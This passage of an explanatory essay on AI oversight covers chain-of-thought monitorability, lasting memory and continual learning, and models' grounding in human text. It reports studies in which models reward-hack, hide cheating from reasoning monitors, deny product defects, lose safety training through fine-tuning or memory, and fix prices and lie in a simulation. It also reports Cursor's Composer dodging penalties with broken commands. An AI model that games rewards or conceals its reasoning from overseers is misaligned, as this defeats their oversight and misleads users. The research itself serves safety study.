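- In the second, the model scored pairs of responses that people had rated equally good. The wrong reward favored whichever response came from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- In the third, the model wrote programs, and the wrong reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

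With the wrong rewards, the models cheated at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% on programming. With the correct rewards, they cheated at most 15% of the time. A monitor that read only the reasoning flagged 18% of the cheating. In the first task, a model might reason mainly about how to stay within the limit, then write three times as much as it allowed. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped a little on two of the tasks but not on the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

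Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that training changes a model's behavior, but the model still reasons about what its prompt asks. For example, reinforcement learning can make long answers more likely without the model writing that long answers score better. Removing the word limit, so that the prompt no longer contradicted the reward, did not help on average.

These rewards were wrong every time, whereas a real training task is more likely to have a flaw that only some answers exploit. The monitor also saw only the reasoning, and counting the words would have revealed the cheating on length. Still, the result is worrying because flawed rewards are hard to avoid on complex tasks, where nobody can check every result perfectly, and the damage can occur even if developers make no mistake in handling the chain of thought.

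Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. After a first training run, another AI model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and writes eight guesses about what the reward favors. The researchers keep the guess that most improves an untrained model's score when added to the prompt. They then restart training with that guess added to the prompt in half of the attempts, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the guess. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85% on average. The models still cheated in 79% of cases, down from 87%, but they often wrote down what they were doing, as in "We need to produce buggy solution".

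The method needs a second training run, and on the scoring task the monitor also began to flag models that had learned from the correct reward. A developer with an accurate description of the flaw might do better to fix the reward instead. The method makes most sense when the flaw is hard to fix or the developer isn't sure the description is right.

### Length penalties and documents about monitoring

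Every token of reasoning costs money, so developers have good reason to reward brevity. Anwar and colleagues used a typical penalty that applies only when all of a model's attempts at a question are correct:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest − median length)

Attempts at or below the median length keep the full reward of 1. If the median is 1,000 tokens and the longest attempt is 3,000, a 2,000-token attempt earns 0.5.

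They applied this penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 training steps. On graduate-level science questions, the average chain of thought shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. An AI judge rated coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, and they combined the two ratings by taking the square root of their product. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on these questions. It fell by 0.24 on competition mathematics and by 0.09 on a broader exam.

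The model dropped two thirds of its sentences but lost only about 8% of its score on the science questions. I would have expected a larger loss, and the result suggests that much of the text was of little use to a reader. But these were exam questions, and the judge rated whether the reasoning supported the answer. A penalty might remove a passing remark that a monitor needs, such as one about an unauthorized shortcut, as readily as a repeated calculation.

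Training a model on text about monitoring can make its chain of thought less informative, even without any reward. Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. The first documents taught it to hide product defects from customers. Later ones described a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, yet the model kept denying defects and its reasoning revealed less of what it was doing. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model denied the defect in 56% of its responses about faulty products, compared with under 1% before this training, and the monitor caught 40% of the denials.

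Leading models have probably been trained on some of the many online documents about how developers monitor AI systems. But such documents make up a tiny share of their training text, whereas Haskins and colleagues used a high concentration of them on a model that had already learned to conceal. Developers could also filter these documents out.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

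In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

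Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that prevention would have taken little work. Someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of missing it would have been 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have found the smaller error only about 1% of the time. To look for that one, engineers could run an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks, although it says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It also notes that Anthropic's risk reports did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top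 priority.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. But OpenAI later built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found that AI graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Second, it checked monitorability scores, which had stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no effect on the score. Third, it deliberately graded reasoning in a series of experiments, all but one of which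 affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The properties it measured in the reasoning did not change substantially.

OpenAI showed outsiders a draft of its findings, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees with the findings. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

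The remaining concern is mostly about rare remarks. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning its goals without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer tentatively estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such disclosures. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would mainly have lost early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also learn not to mention theirs.

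Training runs are now so large that even very weak pressure on the chain of thought could add up. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of the scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole run came to ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% is 1.5 billion tokens, which is probably more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly such training does damage. The run's true size is a commercial secret, and the reviewer says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

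Both of Redwood's posts suggest that accidents may matter less than the pressure developers apply in normal training. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the post on Anthropic, guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt mostly attributes this to spillover, because Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer, where graders see it. Models may also inherit uninformative reasoning from older models whose outputs they learn from, according to the review of OpenAI's findings. Some developers also grade reasoning on purpose. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that the developers of the open-weight model MiniMax-M1 say they trained against its chain of thought, and that many other open-weight developers don't say whether they do.

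### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

One way to repair the damage is to reward a model when a monitor can read its reasoning well. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes roughly this approach, using rewards from a fixed monitor and a check on outcomes, and tests the trained model with three other monitors. But such training may teach a model to write reasoning that suits only the monitor that rewarded it. Anwar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only small, inconsistent gains.

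Their own method uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer that follows, which they measure by mutual information, meaning how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. The procedure then compares how likely an answer is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains:

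reward = log P(answer | own reasoning) − log (average P(answer | each reasoning))

The result is divided by the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help anyone predict the answer.

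Some of the same researchers had already used this reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prevent damage while training a model against a monitor. To repair damage afterwards, they stopped giving extra credit to chains of thought already in the most informative quarter, so that training would concentrate on the rest. They also added a penalty for changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, a model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which, say, an innocent phrase meant that it was about to cheat.

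They tried the method on the three damaged models described above:

| Source of damage | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Score 0.31 points below the original | 56% of the loss recovered, 80% of the token savings kept |
| Training against a monitor | Cheats in 86.3% of attempts, monitor catches 1.4% of the cheating | Cheats in 26.6%, monitor catches 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Denies defects in 55.6% of responses, monitor catches 39.5% of denials | Denies them in 24.5%, monitor catches 93.1% |

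The share of all attempts in which the second model cheated undetected fell from about 85% to 17%, while false alarms stayed below 4%. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheating but also flagged a fifth of the honest attempts.

The first model regained 42% of its lost monitorability on the broad exam and only 24% on competition mathematics, less than the "most or all" claimed in the abstract. Rewarding longer reasoning alone did about as well for this model. It did not work for the second model, where the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating when the reasoning was the same length.

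Much of the improvement came from changed behavior. The researchers swapped chains of thought between the damaged and repaired versions of the second model. The repaired version solved more problems mostly because it wrote reasoning that the damaged version could also turn into correct programs. This is welcome, but it means that the repair partly replaced the cheating instead of exposing it, so a developer who repaired a damaged model to learn what it had been hiding might no longer find the evidence.

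### Would the repair work on a leading model?

The largest model in these experiments has about 120 billion weights and was released in 2025. The researchers had also damaged the models deliberately, using a known method and a few hundred training steps. A leading model's reasoning develops over much longer training, and several kinds of pressure may affect it at once.

Another problem is the amount of computation the method needs. It has to calculate the probability of every answer after every chain of thought for the same prompt, which means 64 calculations for a group of eight attempts. That is manageable for exam questions, but an agent's attempt may contain hundreds of actions, and Anwar and colleagues say that sampling and scoring alternatives at each step would require increasing amounts of computation. They also don't know whether the gains would persist after further training or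 in a model that actively tried to evade monitors.

More fundamentally, the method can only change what a model tends to write. Redwood similarly thinks the damage mostly affects a model's tendency to write its thoughts down, not its need to. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that the model generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Training might strengthen that habit, but it would not remove the model's ability to suppress information.

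### Which losses can developers avoid?

Accidental grading takes the least work to prevent, at a few person-weeks plus the upkeep of the checks. Deliberate grading is also easy to stop, but the developer then gives up a direct way to train out bad behavior that shows only in the reasoning. Length penalties trade informativeness for savings in tokens. In the experiment on science questions, recovering 56% of the lost informativeness meant giving up 20% of those savings, which would be expensive for a company with a billion users.

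Spillover and flawed rewards will be harder to eliminate, because developers have to grade answers and can't do it perfectly. Yan and Hewitt's remedy would require running reinforcement learning twice, and for some leading models that stage may now cost as much as pretraining. Developers might save money by repairing only the final model, as Anwar and colleagues did, but they would have to repeat the repair for each new model. Training on older models' outputs can also pass the damage on to newer models, so a developer that fixed its training today might still see uninformative reasoning a generation or two later.

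Avoiding these losses could keep readable reasoning useful for longer. An earlier section used an illustrative 3% monthly chance that training ruins it and a 2% chance that a new architecture displaces it. If the combined risk stays at 5% a month, the median remaining life is about 14 months. If better training practices halved the first risk, the median would rise to about 20 months. This gain applies only to everyday monitoring, because safety cases depend on what models can't do without writing out their reasoning, and none of these repairs changes that.

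## How long will AI systems go without lasting memory?

AI systems already have some lasting memory, mostly stored as text. ChatGPT carries facts about its users from one conversation to the next, coding agents read notes saved in earlier sessions, and OpenAI offers assistants that keep working while their owners are away. But the weights of the leading models apparently still don't change between releases. Fixed weights matter more for oversight than a lack of text memory does, because anyone can read and delete stored text, but nobody knows how to reliably read or delete what a model has learned in its billions of weights.

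### Why forgetting helps overseers

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers today train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Government testers therefore examine the same model that customers will use, and their results hold until the next version.

A model's behavior depends on its weights and the text in its context window. Testers can't try every possible text, but they can try thousands and expect a model with the same weights to behave similarly on similar text. Lasting memory adds a third input, which depends on everything that has happened to that particular copy of the model. Tests before release usually cover only the case where this memory is empty, but six months later every user's copy has a different memory.

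Testers could give an AI system invented memories, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, one of a series of forum posts on AI systems that learn in use, argues that chains of cause and effect from months of real work are much harder to imitate. For example, an agent might trust a colleague's files because of something that happened in March, and that trust might affect what it does in May. Testing copies of deployed agents at regular intervals would be more realistic, but it would cost far more.

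Forgetting also limits the damage from any one session. If a malicious web page misleads an agent, the next session still starts from the same known state, and investigators can rerun the task from that state to see what went wrong.

Without lasting memory, an AI system's intentions can't build up across sessions either. Suppose an agent notices that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest, and decides which should come first. If it has no memory, it loses that decision when its context window is cleared, but with memory it can save the decision, reason further from it next week, and end up with goals that nobody tested. If many copies share one memory, they all inherit those goals.

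The lack of lasting memory gives only incomplete protection. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a session may reach the same conclusion that another session reached and forgot in a similar situation. Agents can also leave information in their surroundings. In July 2026, for example, some agents built a shared message board.

Some kinds of memory would help overseers. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) is mostly a warning, but it notes that people can't watch everything an agent does and may have to rely on the agent's own record. Memory could also make confessions more useful. OpenAI removes a model's earlier reasoning from its context window after each answer, so a model asked to explain its behavior later may no longer have the relevant facts.

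### Notes, vectors and weights

AI systems first gained lasting memory in the form of text. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, when it could save short facts about a user, and in April 2025 let it draw on all of a user's past conversations. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a new version from June 2026, called Dreaming, which also revises memories over time. Paying users in the US got it first, and free users were due to follow within weeks. Coding agents use a simpler method. For example, Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, starts each session by reading a file called CLAUDE.md, where a programmer or the agent can write down lessons.

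In September 2026 OpenAI went further with dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carries what it knows between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that by early December OpenAI was extending dots to Plus, Pro and Business customers worldwide. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents' memories, calls persistent memory a standard component of agents in production.

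A memory can also consist of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many products already use vectors as an index. The software turns each note into a vector, finds the notes closest to the current question and puts their text in the model's context window. An overseer can still read those notes, though it may be hard to tell why the search picked them.

In true vector memory, the model takes in the numbers directly. For example, a 2025 method called Cartridges compresses a collection of documents into a much smaller set of stored activations. The developer generates practice conversations about the documents and adjusts the activations until the model responds as if it had the full text in its context window. People can read the documents behind a cartridge, but an agent's own vector memories might not correspond to any text. If the agent could use these memories without producing tokens,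 they would also remove the limit on hidden reasoning described earlier. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues still described vector memory as something systems might adopt in future.

The best-documented case of weights that change with use is Composer, a coding model made by the programming-tools company Cursor. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* explains how the company retrains the model on real users' responses to it. Cursor can release a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. Each checkpoint must first pass Cursor's quality checks, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, which dates the announcement to March 26, 2026.

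All users share each Composer checkpoint, which stays fixed until the next one replaces it, so Composer doesn't learn separately from each user. But Cursor releases checkpoints so quickly that it could release 67 more during a two-week outside safety evaluation.

| Where the experience goes | In use | Can an overseer read it? | Can an overseer delete it? | How to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | ChatGPT since February 2024, now common | Yes, given enough time | Yes, but copies and summaries may remain | Give the same notes to the same model |
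| Vectors in place of text | Research methods such as Cartridges (2025) | Partly, if they match known documents | Yes, in whole blocks | Load the same vectors into the same model |
| Weights | Composer since March 2026, shared by all users | Not reliably | Only by going back to an earlier version | Test every new version |

### A hundred sessions in notes or in weights

Suppose two agents have each worked 100 sessions for the same company. One wrote a 500-word note after each session, and the other updated its weights instead. In session 37, a supplier convinced both that invoices under $5,000 don't need approval.

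The first agent's notes come to 50,000 words, which a person could read in about three and a half hours and an AI monitor in moments. An overseer can find the note containing the false rule, delete it, and compare how the agent handles a test invoice with and without it. If nobody knows which note is causing the error, the overseer can repeat the test 100 times, leaving out a different note each time. Deleting one note may not be enough, because another might repeat the rule, but a careful reader could find that one too.

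With the second agent, the overseer would see only that many numbers had changed slightly. Someone who already suspected a problem with invoices could test for it, but the overseer would have nothing to read that might raise the suspicion. If the company had saved the weights from before session 37, it could go back to them and redo the training for the 63 later sessions, but that would produce a new model, and testers would have to start again. Oxford AIGI compares deleting a document to correcting a reference, and editing a lesson out of the weights to brain surgery.

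One disadvantage of notes is that the first agent could pass on everything it had learned by copying a few files. Someone who wanted to steal what the second agent had learned would need its weights, which companies guard closely. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions this as one way text memory could be more dangerous, though it still favors text overall.

### Readable notes can still go wrong

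Memories in real products can be hard to delete or fully inspect. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reports that when users delete a chat, ChatGPT keeps the memories it derived from that chat. Even where a product lets people inspect its memory, they see only its current contents. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, points out that they can't see what the system has discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

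Repeated rewriting can also distort text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a preference can change in strength as a system summarizes its own summaries. "Usually likes short emails" might become "likes short emails" and then "insists on short emails". If, for example, each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping the word "usually", the chance that it would still be there after 20 rewrites would be 0.95^20, or 36%. The paper suggests measuring such drift by turning the current memory and an accurate reference record into vectors and comparing them, which works only if someone has kept such a record.

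*MemAudit* (2026) tests how much about a user can be recovered from an agent's memory. It finds that making the memory store larger and more structured can make it harder to audit without clearly improving retrieval.

Attackers can use memory too. *DriftGuard* cites attacks that plant a false memory through a single use of a tool, or through a web page that the agent reads. Others hide an instruction that takes effect only in a later session. Most safety filters check one prompt or one response at a time, so they tend to miss harm that began in a session weeks earlier. A different paper with the same name, *MemAudit* (2026), describes a method that traces harmful behavior to the memories that caused it and removes them. This is possible because the memories are separate items. However, the method sometimes deletes useful memories, and an attacker who plants enough false ones may still defeat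 it.

### Why new learning damages old learning

Continual learning, which here means updating a deployed model's weights from experience, faces a problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task worsens performance on an old one. For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1, where the error on that task is zero. Training on only the new task then moves w to 3, and the error on the old task rises to 4. Training on both tasks together would set w to 2, with an error of 1 on each.

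Real models have so many weights that some setting usually works well for both the old task and the new one, but training on the new task alone doesn't push the weights toward that setting. Developers can mix in examples of the old task, though this takes more computing power. People usually worry that the model will lose skills, but Oxford AIGI points out that the effects of safety training are stored in the same weights, so the model could also stop refusing dangerous requests.

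One way to limit the damage is to change fewer weights. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 16,384 rows and columns, it contains 268 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 524,288 numbers, or 0.2% as many. An adapter is also easy to remove, which makes it a partial exception to the rule that nobody can delete what a model has learned in its weights. But removing it deletes everything it has learned, good and bad.

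Sparse memory fine-tuning uses a model with a very large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. It updates only the slots that the new material activates more strongly than usual. In 2025, researchers at Meta taught a model new facts using three methods, then checked how well it still answered older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% with a low-rank adapter and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

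Other methods build the learning into the model's normal operation. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights while it reads its input. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the turn of 2025, contains a small network that serves as a memory and learns as the text goes by. At each step it updates its weights, M, like this:

S = η × (previous S) − θ × (gradient of the error)

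M = (1 − α) × (previous M) + S

The error measures how badly the memory predicts the current input, so a surprising input changes the memory more. S carries some of that surprise over to the next few steps, with η controlling how long it lasts and θ how strongly it counts. α controls how fast old memories fade. In the original design, this memory helps with long texts, and it would last beyond the session only if a developer saved M. Nested Learning, a later Google proposal, uses many such memories that update at different speeds, so some track the last few sentences while others change slowly over a long period.

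*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) suggests that no single method is best. It turned existing benchmarks into sequences in which new subjects arrive, facts change and agents accumulate experience. Methods that stored lessons in the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards could mislead it. The paper concludes that some lessons have to go into the weights, while others can stay in the software around the model.

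Text and weights may also work better together. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the idea that a model can update its weights more selectively if it uses its context to work out what kind of task it faces. Chan also warned that many alignment techniques assume a single unchanging model.

### Evidence that memory changes behavior

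The clearest evidence that further training can weaken a model's safety dates from 2023, when Qi and colleagues got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safety, though less. A model that learned from its users would be undergoing similar training all the time.

The choice of training examples seems to strongly affect whether a model stays safe as it learns. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sorts examples by the size of their gradients, meaning how strongly each one pushes the model's weights to change. After the model trained on the examples with the largest gradients, small further changes to its weights were enough to make it unsafe, whereas training on examples with moderate gradients left it about as robust as the original. This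 is a problem for continual learning because the examples with the largest gradients are often the surprising ones that an agent most needs to learn from. The update rule in Titans is designed to learn most from these examples, but it updates a separate memory, and nobody has shown that the same problem occurs there.

Memory can make an AI system less safe without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent a memory of its own earlier programming work and then asked it for harmful programs. It refused about 99% of the requests without the memory and about 54% with it, even though the memory came from ordinary work and not from an attack. A plausible reason is that the model imitated the many examples of completed tasks in its memory. Testing the agent with an empty memory would have greatly overstated how often it would refuse later.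 An overseer could at least reverse the change by clearing the memory.

Evidence on gradual drift is weaker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents that learned from experience behaved noticeably differently after about 1,000 interactions. Agents with more varied experience drifted faster, and no single step looked abnormal. An assistant that handles 100 requests a day would reach 1,000 in ten days, but the survey treats the figure as an order of magnitude, so it could take a day or three months. Real work may also be nothing like the simulations. Oxford AIGI's examples of drift are thought experiments, such as a model that learns to give in when users argue with its refusals.

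The most useful evidence from a real product is Cursor's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, daily.dev's summary of the company's post, reports modest benefits. Users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less time. But the model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty when it was likely to fail, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed this, and it did little harm. A model that learned to flatter users or hide its mistakes would be harder to catch, because its scores would improve.

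### What developers want from memory

Demand for better memory is strong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. An employee who is corrected repeatedly eventually stops making the mistake, but an agent will keep making it unless the lesson is in its notes and it applies them correctly. This is more annoying with always-on assistants, because people expect someone who has worked for them for months to know how they like things done.

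It's less clear that meeting this demand requires changing the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* finds it plausible that readable memories will be enough to automate most office work. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues that an AI system could never invent new fields, and then further fields based on them, by keeping centuries of new knowledge in its context window. Language models do badly with large amounts of connected, unfamiliar material in their context windows. Byrnes may be right, but most jobs don't require inventing new fields.

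Text also has a commercial advantage. AgentWiki's *Continual learning agents* explains that Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, argues that lessons kept in text carry over when a customer moves to a new model. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so a customer who upgraded would have to train it again. Developers release new leading models every few months, so retraining could cancel much of an adapter's benefit.

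The more developers build around text memories, the harder it gets to switch to weight-based learning. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the same series, expects developers to write tools that assume memories are readable, to share those memories between agents, and to use them to find bugs. Weight-based learning would then have to be considerably better than text memories before anyone adopted it. The post compares this with readable reasoning, which developers now find so useful that a replacement has to offer more than it once would have.

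### What stands in the way of changing weights

Serving separate weights to every user would be expensive. In a model with 100 layers, adding an adapter of the size described above to four matrices in each layer would take about 210 million numbers, or 420 megabytes at two bytes each. For a billion users, the adapters would take up 420 petabytes, while 50,000 words of notes per user would need about 300 terabytes, or 1,400 times less. Running the adapters is probably a bigger problem than storing them. Companies keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, and with adapters the server would have to fetch and apply a different one for each user. A company with a few thousand business customers could manage this much more easily than one with a billion individual users.

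Sharing one set of weights avoids that cost but creates a privacy problem, because something the model learned from one customer could appear in its answers to another. Privacy rules may also let people demand that a company erase their data. The company can delete a note, but it can't yet show convincingly that a model has forgotten one person's conversations. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) calls for limits on how long systems keep sensitive conversations and for enforceable rights to erasure, including ways to make a model unlearn.

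Frequent weight updates would also make models harder to test. If 1,000 corporate customers each had their own weights and updated them daily, testers would face 1,000 new models a day. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers approved, and evaluating it again whenever it passes that limit. Nobody yet knows which measure of drift would track safety. Continuous testing has a drawback too, since a model that learns from everything it does may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Developers could repeat a little safety training after every update, which might limit bad habits, but they would still have to find out whether it had worked.

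These obstacles are weakest inside the laboratories. A developer's internal research agents serve a few thousand employees, work on company data and don't need to pass a public release process. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies will keep agents with unrestricted weight updates mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them to the public. If so, the public would continue to use models with fixed weights while the weights of the most capable agents kept changing, and outsiders might not find out.

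### Which kind of memorylessness has ended?

The leading assistants no longer forget everything between sessions. Programmers can still send a request to a model with an empty context window, but people who use ChatGPT or a coding agent usually get a model that has information from earlier sessions. OpenAI was testing memory in ChatGPT less than 15 months after releasing it in November 2022. The age-based estimate of nine and a half more years failed to predict this change because it covered fixed weights and empty memory as a single feature.

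As far as anyone has disclosed, no leading product uses memory that people can't read, and the leading laboratories don't appear to let their main models' weights change with use. They seem to have practical reasons for this, rather than a aim of protecting oversight. Text memory is cheap, still works after a model is upgraded, and doesn't damage what the model already knows. Those reasons should hold for some time for ordinary consumers. They are weaker for large business customers and weakest for the laboratories' own research agents, where a small gain in ability could justify great expense.

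Fixed weights could also stop being useful for safety before any leading developer adopts continual learning. If a developer replaces a version of a model before a test of it is finished, the result won't apply to the version people are using. Cursor has already cut the time between versions of one model to five hours, using ordinary reinforcement learning and without solving catastrophic forgetting.

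## How long will imitation of people shape what models do?

Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to retrain Composer, could also weaken the third feature, models' grounding in human text. Nearly every language model still starts by imitating people, and probably will for years. But developers now use far more of their computing power for training that rewards results, and it's harder to tell how much the imitation still determines what a model does after that training.

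### Why imitating people might make a model safer

Early writing on AI safety often imagined a machine that followed instructions with disastrous results. It would turn the solar system into paperclips when asked to make paperclips, or kill everything that could get cancer when asked to eliminate cancer. In *o1 is a bad idea*, a post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that GPT-4 didn't plan like this. Nobody has managed to write down exactly what people value, because nearly every human concept is relevant, but language models learned workable versions of those concepts from text. Demski admits in the comments that this was easier than expected.

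Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for getting anything done in the world. The text already exists, so the model can score better only by predicting it better. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from late 2024, adds that such a model has no reason to tell strategic lies and is under only weak pressure to surpass the people it copies. But perfect prediction would take more than human ability, because the model has to predict line by line a proof that its author may have spent a month on.

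### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes how this early imitation could carry over into a finished assistant. It compares a pretrained model to an author with an enormous cast of characters. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The model learns to portray real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction. Later training on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" adjusts the model's weights until the Assistant behaves as the developer wants. On this view, people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with that one character.

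If so, every training example works like evidence about who the Assistant is:

new odds = old odds × P(example | malicious) / P(example | careful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious programmer plants a security flaw in half of all programs while a careful one leaves a flaw in 1%. Each flawed program in the training data multiplies the odds by 50, so two of them raise the odds to 2.5 to 1. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, both programmers would have supplied one, and the odds would not change.

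Experiments show roughly this pattern. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. When other researchers used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the model didn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues still think it goes too far to say that later training only updates such odds.

Some odd behavior also makes sense on this view. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That answer more plausibly came from science fiction and essays about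 AI than from a company's training, which is unlikely to have rewarded it.

Evidence from inside models also supports the theory. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activations in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of general malice, and the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that marks the Assistant. It exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding what a model kept from pretraining than what it learned later, which would make the theory look stronger than it is.

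The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain both humanlike behavior and its absence. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 is 8 and then immediately denied it. Few people would do either. Marks and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the model was trying to portray a competent character but lacked the skill.

### What imitation doesn't guarantee

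Human text includes the words of many liars, and a model has to learn how they operate to predict what they write. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as some people in business do. So a humanlike model won't necessarily behave well, but people can recognize its misbehavior.

Since the Assistant is an AI, the AIs in its training text may influence it most, and many of those are villains like HAL 9000. Tice and colleagues (2026) showed that adding more descriptions of malign AI behavior to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of benign behavior made it behave better.

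A deeper doubt is that a model can predict people without being like them, just as an actor can play a saint without being one. Critics often draw language models as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. In that picture, the model has aims of its own behind the character it plays. At the other extreme, the model may have no more aims than a computer's operating system, so that only the characters it plays have any. Marks and colleagues don't know where models fall between these extremes.

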